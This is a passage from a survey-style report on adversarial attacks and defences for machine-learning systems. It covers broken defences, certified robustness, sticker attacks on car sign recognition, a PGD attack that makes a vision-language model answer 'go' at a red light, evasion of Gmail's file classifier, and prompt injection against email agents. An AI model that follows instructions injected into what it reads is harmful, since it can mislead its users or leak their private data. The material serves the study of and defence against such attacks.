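Tramèr and colleagues did all this with well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. A common mistake among designers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences that included adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, as with thermometer encoding.

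Breaking a defence can take little time. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) comes with a keystroke-by-keystroke recording of an attack on a defence published at a leading security conference. The attack took two and a half hours from the first look at the code to the final break.

The failures continued after 2020. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that a network had very little robustness to attack, even though its gradients looked meaningful to people, which might seem a sign of robustness.

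The three surveys cover 32 defences, and only the two based on adversarial training kept their claimed robustness. These counts can't be used to estimate how often defences fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas, and some of the 32 fail for the same reason. But expert reviewers had accepted at least 22 of the defences at leading conferences. Readers of those papers would have had little chance of telling which claims would hold up.

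### Rules for testing a defence

These failures changed how researchers test defences. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need to test it with a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues also reject any artificial limit on the attacker's computing power, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make the network more robust.

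They also want claims that someone can refute, for example that a network keeps 90% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full access. They recommend counting the best attack for each picture. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on a different half of the test pictures. Reporting only one gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker can try both, so the right figure is zero.

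Some results suggest that a defence is hiding its gradient:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker who can't see inside the network does better than one who can.
- Random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Some pictures survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

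There was a warning sign before anyone broke thermometer encoding. Adversarial examples made on a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack cut it only to 80%.

Researchers soon began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues studied defences that add random noise inside the network, and argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the signs don't cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had warned of this themselves. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a longer checklist and describes its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete test.

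*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes planting adversarial examples in the defended model to test whether an attack can find them. If the attack misses them, its failure to find others is no evidence that the model is robust. Passing the test is only modest evidence that the attack is strong enough, because the planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones.

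Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to choose a loss, the quantity that the attack tries to raise, for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. Some designers had chosen losses that could reach their maximum without causing an error, so even a perfect search could fail. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

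### The leaderboard and adversarial training

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues disagree in part. They maintain RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks including modified versions of PGD. They argue that a fixed test is mostly accurate enough if the leaderboard restricts which defences can enter. A network must generally have nonzero gradients, make no random choices, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies a picture. These conditions rule out the three causes of obfuscated gradients almost one for one. Anyone who finds a stronger attack on an entry can submit the result, and the ranking uses the lowest known robust accuracy.

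Those submissions have lowered the scores of some entries. One entry added an operation called MeanSparse to the network in first place and took the lead with 75.3% under AutoAttack. Then an attack that approximated the operation's gradient reduced the score to 73.1%, slightly below that of the original network. The operation had apparently made errors harder to find without making them rarer. Another entry fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when someone tested it on adversarial examples from the network it was built on. So the fixed test is good, but even with the restrictions it can overstate robustness by several points.

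The top-ranked network on CIFAR-10 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The top-ranked network on ImageNet is a large vision transformer. Both use adversarial training. The table compares them with older and undefended networks.

| Data and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
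|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best entry | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial training, ResNet-50, 2019 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best entry | 78.6% | 59.7% |

These scores date from the spring of 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a paper from June, lists the same two leaders. Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% in their own strongest white-box test, and later attacks by other people have lowered that by less than two points, a much better record than those of the other defences. Robust accuracy has improved since 2018, but the best CIFAR-10 network still gets about one in four pictures wrong when an attacker may make changes that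 people hardly notice, and the best ImageNet network gets two in five wrong when the changes may be only half as large.

The ImageNet leader has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50, but it is also a larger and more modern network, so comparing the two doesn't show whether robustness lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and finds that adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy substantially. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem about strong and weak features predicts such a loss, but this comparison can't show that their mechanism causes it.

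Protection against one kind of change also doesn't carry over reliably to others. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, and three adversarially trained ones between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but the weakness in fog matters for uses such as driverless cars, which encounter fog far more often than PGD attacks.

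### Guarantees from random noise

A better attack could still lower the 73.7% figure. Certified robustness would end this uncertainty, but an exact proof requires checking how a network behaves everywhere near a picture. In early 2019, nobody had done this for networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Looser methods can also come with low accuracy on clean pictures. One CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.2% at 8/255, but it classifies only 44.7% of clean pictures correctly.

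Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided looking inside the network. Their method takes any classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, that holds a vote. It makes many copies of the picture $x$, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in each copy, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives the winning answer on a noisy copy and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to $x$ with an $\ell_2$ length below

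$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the result of the vote. As before, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two terms are 2.33 and −2.33, so

$$R=0.25\times(2.33+2.33)\approx1.16$$

The proof identifies the classifier that would be easiest to disturb among those that answer correctly on 99% of the noisy copies. For a push in a particular direction, this classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the push. If 1% of the copies lie beyond that boundary, it must be 2.33 standard deviations from the picture, a distance of 1.16. As the attacker moves the picture towards the boundary, the noisy copies move with it. More than half of them stay on the correct side until the picture itself reaches the boundary, so the correct answer keeps winning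 the vote until then. Every other classifier that answers correctly on 99% of the copies is at least as hard to disturb.

This is the same arithmetic as in Ford and colleagues' theorem about errors in noise, except that the distance here limits how close the vote's errors can be, rather than how far away a classifier's errors can be.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. If all of 1,000 noisy copies of a picture get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which certifies a radius of 1.23 at $\sigma = 0.5$. Certifying a radius of 1.9 takes 100,000 runs of the network on one picture, all giving the same answer.

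In return, the method works for a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify classifiers for full-size ImageNet pictures, which no other kind of certified defence could then do:

| Certified $\ell_2$ radius | Pictures classified correctly with a certificate | Clean accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

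More noise allows larger certificates but makes the pictures harder to recognise, which is why clean accuracy falls.

These radii are small. A change of length 1.0 can alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each, or a single pixel by the full range. The radius of 1.16, spread over all 150,528 values of a large photograph, comes to less than one step per value. The leaderboard's ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows an $\ell_2$ length of up to 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone, so a better guarantee would need more information about the network or a network that is more reliable on noisy images.

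A certificate also covers only the kind of change it was computed for, so it gives no protection against an attacker who crops the picture or puts a large sticker on the object. It guarantees only that the answer won't change, which doesn't help if the original answer was wrong. Smoothing has nevertheless lasted, in the sense that no stronger attack can defeat its guarantee within the stated radius.

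*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the two surviving approaches, adversarial training and smoothing, and finds neither satisfactory for deployed systems that handle both images and text. Adversarial training scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack. Smoothing requires a lot of computation and typically certifies a radius too small to cover all imperceptible changes.

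### Scaling up adversarial training

FAR AI tested the hope that more capable models will be more robust by comparing how fast capability and robustness improve. On CIFAR-10, the results so far are discouraging. Ordinary accuracy is close to 100%. The best robust accuracy rose by about 22 points between Mądry and colleagues' entry and one from October 2020, by another 8 points up to 2024, and not at all in the next two years.

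Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the problem was just a shortage of computation. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, which they made with image generators of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula that other researchers had used for language models:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

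$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants fitted to the results, and $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones. Larger networks and more pictures shrink the first two terms towards zero, but neither reduces $E$. With good synthetic pictures, the best use of ten times as much computation was to make the network about 3.6 times larger and train it on about 2.7 times as many pictures.

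The formula showed that earlier teams had used computation inefficiently. Using it, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training computation. With more computation and 300 million synthetic images, they set the present record.

It also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic pictures as good as real ones. It estimates the human level at about 90% too. Reaching that level on this task, which is sorting tiny pictures into ten classes, would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. Training the record-holding network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations. By the same kind of estimate, $10^{30}$ is about 25 million times the number used to train Llama 7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters.

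A forecast over nearly nine orders of magnitude deserves some suspicion. All the networks came from one family and were trained with a standard method. A better method could change every constant in the formula, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will have to come from better algorithms and designs. The nearer part of the curve is more trustworthy, and it implies that another tenfold or hundredfold increase in computation with current methods will bring only a modest gain.

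The human level is below 100% because the attack sometimes changes what the picture shows. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of all attacked pictures. One picture originally showed a horse, but people no longer saw a horse in it after the attack. If all such pictures are among the 26% that the network gets wrong, nearly two fifths of its apparent errors are not clearly errors.

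This fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations made with robust networks change what people see. It also means the leaderboard makes the best networks look about 26 points below human performance on CIFAR-10, when the gap is about 16. Bartoldson and colleagues propose that attacks should produce only pictures that still match their label, which would be a better test but harder to automate.

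Larger networks remain untested on harder data. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, a robust ImageNet model might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) raised the size of the largest adversarially trained models from about 200 million parameters to 1 billion, a tenth of the lower figure. Cost is a serious obstacle to going further, because the largest language models are already very expensive to train without adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues cite several groups that discuss whether making such models robust is difficult or even futile.

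Developers can also let a model work longer on each answer. Go programs do this by searching more positions, but KataGo remained vulnerable to FAR AI's later adversary even with a very long search. KataGo's search relies on its own network to judge positions, so extra search probably helps little where the network keeps making the same mistake. A language model that reasons at length before answering could have a similar problem, since one model produces every step. But it might also notice on a second look that something is wrong, so the Go result is a reason to test longer reasoning under attack but doesn't establish whether it would help.

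## Attacks on deployed systems: staged tests, incidents and surveys

Robust accuracy measures how well a network performs when an attacker can feed it an altered image file directly. Someone trying to fool a car or a mail filter must get the change past obstacles such as a camera, other software or a person. Three kinds of evidence help show how much of the vulnerability remains in deployed systems. Staged tests, in which researchers attack a system themselves, show what is possible under the conditions they chose. Incident records show what real attackers have done, but include only the attacks that somebody noticed. Surveys show what the people who run these systems know and worry about.

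### A stop sign with stickers

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and got a neural network to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They made the stickers look like graffiti, which most people ignore. In a stationary test, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. They then drove towards it at up to 20 mph, filmed it with a phone camera mounted on the car, and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as a success only if the network classified the sign as the speed limit they had chosen.

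| Change to the stop sign | Network trained on | Stationary photographs | Frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers like graffiti lettering | American signs | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers in an abstract pattern | Mostly German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The conditions favoured the attackers, who had built both networks and knew all the weights. They also cropped each picture by hand to match the ones they had used to design the attack. With a looser, partly random crop, the abstract stickers produced the attackers' chosen label about 70% of the time on the first network and 60% on the second. The networks still mislabelled the sign 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, and any wrong label is dangerous if it makes a car miss a stop sign.

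A real car also has to find the sign in the scene before it can classify it, and an outside attacker wouldn't normally have the classifier's weights. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether the attack would work without them.

### Tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested this attack and two later ones on commercially available cars. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, from best-selling brands in the United States, and tried to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the car. Since they didn't have the cars' software, they designed the changes to the signs using two public detection networks and relied on the same changes working on the cars.

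Some of the cars recognised only one of the two signs, which left five pairs of car and sign. Wang and colleagues tested each pair with three attacks and two public networks, making 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between laboratory models. One of the attacks had fooled a commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars in this study.

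Part of the reason may be that many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. Wang and colleagues showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as being there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign on only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of approaches. An attack that makes the car detect a false sign only has to work once. With an independent 10% chance at each of the ten moments, it succeeds on $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of approaches.

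Wang and colleagues applied a similar calculation to measurements of the same attacks on laboratory models. Allowing for memory reduced the success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' attack from 57% to 7%, even when the attacker had full access to the model. The success rate of another group's attack fell from 87% to 45%.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car that showed no such memory of stop signs resisted every attack on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two of the attacks fooled did have this memory. The commercial networks may differ too much from the public ones for these attacks to transfer well.

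The tests were limited to cars driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row, so the result for any single combination is weak evidence. The 84 failures together are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely work on these cars.

Attacks that show a car a false sign have worked better than attempts to hide a real one, as the calculation predicts. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that doctored signs made two commercial systems display a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning in 97% of trials, with ten drives past the sign in each scenario. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), had already claimed consistent success against one commercial system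 in real driving conditions. So production cars aren't immune, and the failures Wang and colleagues found apply to attempts to hide a sign. The 2024 and 2025 tests judged success by what the car displayed to the driver, and a wrong speed limit on the dashboard is less dangerous than a car that brakes because of it.

### Other staged attacks

Attackers can interfere with a car's vision using light, shadows, displays and objects in the road, as well as stickers, according to the survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026). In one test, researchers reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign with a round mirror, and the recognition system read it as 80 km/h. In another, flickering lights made stripes appear in the camera's image but not to people nearby. A third group made reflective patches that worked only at night, when headlights lit them.

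These results show that an attacker has many options, but they don't show how well any of them would work in traffic. The tests were run under different conditions, and one of the vehicle-camouflage studies used a scale model and a driving simulator. Gupta and Passerone sensibly judge each attack by the access it needs. Someone who can only touch objects near the road is much less powerful than someone who can send false data to the car or change its software. Gupta and Passerone also cite the crashes of a Tesla in Florida and an Uber test car in Arizona as reasons to improve vision systems, but they don't attribute either crash to an attacker.

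NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* applies the older methods to a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in text. When shown a picture of a red traffic light and asked "should I stop or go?", Google's openly available PaliGemma 2 answered "stop". NVIDIA then used PGD to change the picture.

The model scores every possible next word, and the exponential of the difference between two scores gives the odds of one word against the other. After four steps of the attack, "stop" scored 13.1 and "go" scored 11.8, which made "stop" about four times as likely. After 20 steps, "stop" scored 5.6 and "go" scored 13.7, which made "go" more than 3,000 times as likely. NVIDIA could also make the model answer "eject". Unlike a conventional classifier limited to "stop" and "go", a language model can give an answer its designers never considered.

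The attacker in this demonstration had the model's weights, knew the exact question and could change any pixel. When NVIDIA confined the change to a patch, the attack depended so heavily on placement and lighting that NVIDIA thought it was unlikely to work as a physical sticker. The demonstration shows that adding a language model doesn't remove the old vulnerability, but it provides little evidence about the danger to a car.

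### Recorded incidents

Spammers have been evading filters for decades, and most use simple methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe spam filtering at Facebook, where a spammer may alter a post or change their behaviour to get past the filters. Academic attacks usually assume that the attacker faces a single classifier and learns immediately whether it has blocked a message. On a platform like Facebook, users can't see inside the system, and they may not find out when or why it acted.

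Apruzzese and colleagues also examined phishing pages (pages that imitate real websites to steal passwords) that had confused a security company's detector, and found no evidence of adversarial examples among them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), citing Apruzzese, states that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade software that detects network break-ins.

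How common adversarial attacks are depends partly on the definition. They are common if the term includes spam messages reworded to get past a filter, but there are no recorded cases of attackers computing gradients to find what to change in an input.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. It found that researchers had carried out many of the attacks, either as academic experiments or to warn a company about a flaw. The table shows three of these cases and two from other sources.

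| Target | What happened | Who did it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax office | Stolen photographs and deepfakes passed a face-recognition check | Criminals | $77 million in fraud |
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot | Twitter users taught it to post racist messages | Members of the public | Public backlash |
| Cylance, an antivirus product | Text borrowed from trusted software made malicious files look harmless | Third party that warned the company | None confirmed |
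| Proofpoint, a spam filter | Messages designed on a copy of the filter got past the original | Third party that warned the company | None confirmed |
| Gmail's malware scanner | Small changes to a file sent it to the wrong scanner | Researchers, with Google's permission | None |

The two cases with clear harm were the tax fraud and Tay, and neither involved gradients or tiny perturbations. In the tax fraud, the criminals gave the system a convincing imitation of someone else's face, which might have fooled a person as well. Tay learned from its conversations, so its users could corrupt it just by talking to it.

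The Cylance bypass of 2019 is closer to the research on adversarial examples. The product had a list of features that marked a program as safe, and anyone with a copy could work them out. Adding these features to a malicious file made the classifier label it harmless. Raff and colleagues point out that the bypass rediscovered an attack on spam filters that Lowd and Meek had published in 2005. The Proofpoint attack relied on transfer from a copy of the filter, which outsiders could train using information the filter left in e-mails. Other parts of Proofpoint's system still worked, which limited the risk.

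The Gmail case is the best evidence that gradients can give an attacker a practical advantage. Gmail used a neural network called Magika to identify each attachment's type, so that it could send a PDF, for example, to a specialised PDF scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) fooled Magika 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes of a malicious file. They also showed, as a proof of concept, that a misrouted file could evade Gmail's whole detection system. They could obtain the weights without a break-in because Google had published the same model that it used in production.

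Google has since deployed a defence that keeps part of the system secret. Even a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes now succeeds only 20% of the time. Changing more bytes could raise that rate, however, and Nasr and colleagues note that malware authors have no particular reason to change only a few, since the file only has to keep doing damage and its appearance doesn't matter.

Language models have made possible another kind of attack that needs no gradients. In prompt injection, a model's input contains instructions, as text or images, that its user did not give, and the model follows them. For example, an assistant that summarises e-mail receives the user's request and a stranger's message together. It may not distinguish between them, and may carry out an instruction in the message. The harm depends on what the assistant has permission to do. One that can only write a summary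 may mislead its user, while one that can also open files and send messages might give private data to an outsider.

EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An entry there confirms that a product had a flaw but doesn't by itself show that anyone used the flaw to cause harm.

### What practitioners say

Few companies seem to have treated attacks on their models as an urgent problem. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies in 11 industries in 2020. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, most participants didn't know how to respond to questions about adversarial attacks, and their main worry was poisoned training data. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

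Apruzzese and colleagues found a similar attitude in later studies. In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues reported that many developers had never thought about securing their models. Sun and colleagues found that 41% of the machine-learning mobile apps they studied left their models unprotected. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about defences, and the general response was "Why do so?" Bieringer and colleagues concluded from interviews the same year that most developers didn't understand the subject well enough to secure a working system, although a third felt insecure about such attacks.

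These answers could reflect ignorance or good judgement. Developers who have never considered the problem can't say whether it is serious. But some specialists had thought about it and still gave it low priority. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark, not computing the adversarial change. He also asked why he should give priority to adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection.

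Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% concerned computer vision and 80% used benchmark data. Many companies worried about fraud or network break-ins would have learned little about their own systems from these papers.

All of these surveys date from before companies began giving language models access to e-mail, files and web browsers on a large scale. They are good evidence of how little companies had prepared by 2022, but they don't reliably measure how often companies were attacked, because a company can't report an attack it didn't recognise.

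### The case for managing without robust models

Raff and colleagues conclude that most organisations don't need robust models yet, and they support this with a simple calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that a robust version gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, so its expected cost per input is

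$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p$$

They also assume that the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than others, so its expected cost is

$$(1-A+z)\big[c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\big]$$

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the models are equally good when $z = Ap$. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, $z$ is 0.95 of a percentage point, so a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%.

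Both assumptions favour the robust model, since real attacks sometimes fail against ordinary models and often succeed against robust ones. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed for training. Raff and colleagues say a robust model can require 100 to 1,000 times as much, far above the roughly eightfold increase from standard adversarial training.

But the result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can give up about 48 percentage points of accuracy under the same formulas. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it. A company therefore needs a fairly good estimate of how often attacks occur and how much they cost, and few companies are likely to have one.

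Raff and colleagues suggest estimating the attack rate by carefully checking a random sample of predictions. If a company checks 300 and finds no attacks, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. This works well for common attacks that experts can recognise. A sample of 300 would almost certainly miss attacks that make up one in 10,000 inputs, even though, if each did 100 times the damage, they would matter as much as the attacks on 1% of inputs in the original example.

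Their other suggestions involve changing the system around the model:

- A company can require a credit card or a security key from anyone who wants predictions, which makes repeated probing harder.
- It can retrain the model regularly, so that an attack stops working after a while.
- It can add rules written by people that an attacker can't easily get around.
- It can attach a digital signature to each training example and its label, which reveals later tampering.

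They think the Chinese tax office could have prevented much of the fraud without improving the face-recognition model, by registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys. The example is convincing because the weakness was the decision to treat a face on a screen as proof of identity.

They acknowledge exceptions to their argument. Governments, banks and companies that supply models to others may need robust models because attackers have more to gain from targeting them. Antivirus companies may need them too, because attackers can buy the product and study it at home. They also expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest option for attackers if companies improve only their ordinary security.

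The argument is weakest in its claim that attackers will rarely have full access to a model. Raff and colleagues think getting full access would usually take a break-in, after which the attacker would have easier ways to cause damage. But Gmail's attackers had full access to Magika because Google had released it to the public. Many companies now build products on openly available models, so their attackers may start with most of the weights. On the other hand, Google's defence relied partly on keeping information from attackers, which is the kind of design choice Raff and colleagues recommend.

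### The easier route through ordinary software

An attacker may be able to ignore the model. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier, considers a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier mistakes for a gun. Someone who hacked into the computer could get the same result much more easily by swapping the labels "turtle" and "gun", and this would work even on a perfectly robust model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also found that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

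Schneier compares machine learning with cryptography. Mathematicians have found weaknesses in many codes, but attackers usually get around encryption through flaws in the surrounding software. He expects most attacks on systems that use machine learning to exploit such software flaws too.

His comparison also gives a reason to protect the model. Hackers generally have to break into computers one at a time, and each attempt carries some risk. Sending an adversarial input is safer because the attacker uses the system in the ordinary way. One successful method may also work against many targets. A spammer doesn't need to break into a mail provider if a reworded message will reach millions of inboxes. The Gmail attack had the same appeal because the attacker only had to send an e-mail.

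Schneier's argument is therefore strongest when the attacker wants to damage one particular system and can access its software. It is weaker when a system accepts inputs from anyone, as mail filters, search engines and content moderation systems must.

### Attacks that leave no record

Successful attacks can go unrecorded. This weakens the argument for giving adversarial examples low priority, which relies heavily on the lack of recorded attacks. A successful evasion is by definition an input that the system judged harmless, so if nobody complains about the message or finds the malware, the company's records will list it as legitimate. Analysts tend to review cases in which a detector was uncertain, but gradient attacks such as FGSM can produce confident mistakes. Apruzzese and colleagues studied phishing pages that had visibly confused the detector, so their sample might not have included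 pages that fooled it completely.

Even when investigators find a file that evaded detection, they may not be able to tell how the attacker made it. The same odd-looking bytes could come from a gradient-based attack, trial and error, or a tool that changes files at random.

This objection has limits, because serious harm usually leaves some trace. Banks notice missing money, and companies notice when criminals lock their computers. If gradient attacks had caused many large losses, investigators would probably have found the tools by now. The lack of records is fairly good evidence that such attacks haven't yet caused widespread serious harm, but much weaker evidence about small evasions, such as spam that gets through.

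### Agents that read what strangers write

The past record is also a poor guide to systems that give attackers new opportunities. One example is an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as booking a trip or answering e-mail, with little supervision. Agents read web pages, messages and documents, many of them written by strangers. NVIDIA gives the example of an agent that controls a computer by looking at screenshots, where an attacker may be able to place content by buying a banner advertisement.

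Such an advertisement avoids the camera, shadows and changing light that help make physical attacks unreliable, so a fragile perturbation is more likely to survive. The attacker still needs the model's weights or an attack that transfers, and the advertisement may appear in a different position or size than expected. But an attacker who can show the agent readable text may not need a perturbation at all, because prompt injection could achieve the same result with a plain sentence.

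The sceptics' case relies on real attackers preferring simple tricks, but prompt injection is one of the simplest. It also makes some of Raff and colleagues' measures less useful. Requiring a credit card keeps strangers from querying a model directly, but it doesn't help when the attacker's instructions reach the model through a paying customer's inbox.

Other changes to the system would still help. NVIDIA recommends checking the model's inputs and outputs and adding separate safety controls. A developer can also let an agent read a stranger's e-mail without letting it send files, or make it ask the user before it spends money. These limits work even if the attack on the model succeeds. They also make the agent less useful, because the user has to do or approve the tasks that the agent can no longer do on its own.

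## Privacy: measured links between robustness and data leakage

Prompt injection can make an agent reveal files that it has permission to open. A model can also leak its training data without access to any files. Developers train models on medical records, customer photographs and private messages, and traces of these can remain in the weights. Several experiments suggest that making a model robust to adversarial examples increases this leakage.

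### What an attacker can recover

In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on its own patients, confirming that someone's record was used reveals that they were a patient there. Model inversion reconstructs what a class looks like, such as the face that goes with a name in a face-recognition system. Training-data extraction recovers individual examples, such as a paragraph that a language model repeats word for word.

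Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, and the simplest membership attack exploits this. The attacker computes the model's loss on a record and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network they had trained on half of the pictures. On an equal mix of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time, against 50% for random guessing.

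The attack couldn't confidently identify any member of the training set. It was surest of membership for the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, but it was right about only 48% of them. Its accuracy came from recognising non-members, since the 1% of pictures with the highest loss had all been left out of training.

In the hospital example, suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were patients. An attack that flags 60% of patients and 40% of everyone else has an accuracy of 60%, averaged over the two groups. It flags 600 patients and 39,600 other people, so only about 1.5% of the people it flags were patients. Another attack flags 5% of patients and one in 100,000 of the others. Its average accuracy is only 52.5%, but it flags 50 patients and about one other person, so nearly everyone it flags was a patient.

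Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of members that an attack identifies (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of non-members (the false-positive rate). The low-loss attack scored 0% by this measure. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, had warned that average accuracy can severely underestimate the risk, and proposed a separate risk score for each record.

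Carlini and colleagues also built a better attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). A low loss is weak evidence of membership if the picture is easy, because any decent model would get it right. LiRA corrects for this by training many "shadow models", some with the record in their training data and some without. It turns the model's confidence $c$ in the correct label into a score and compares how likely that score is in the two cases:

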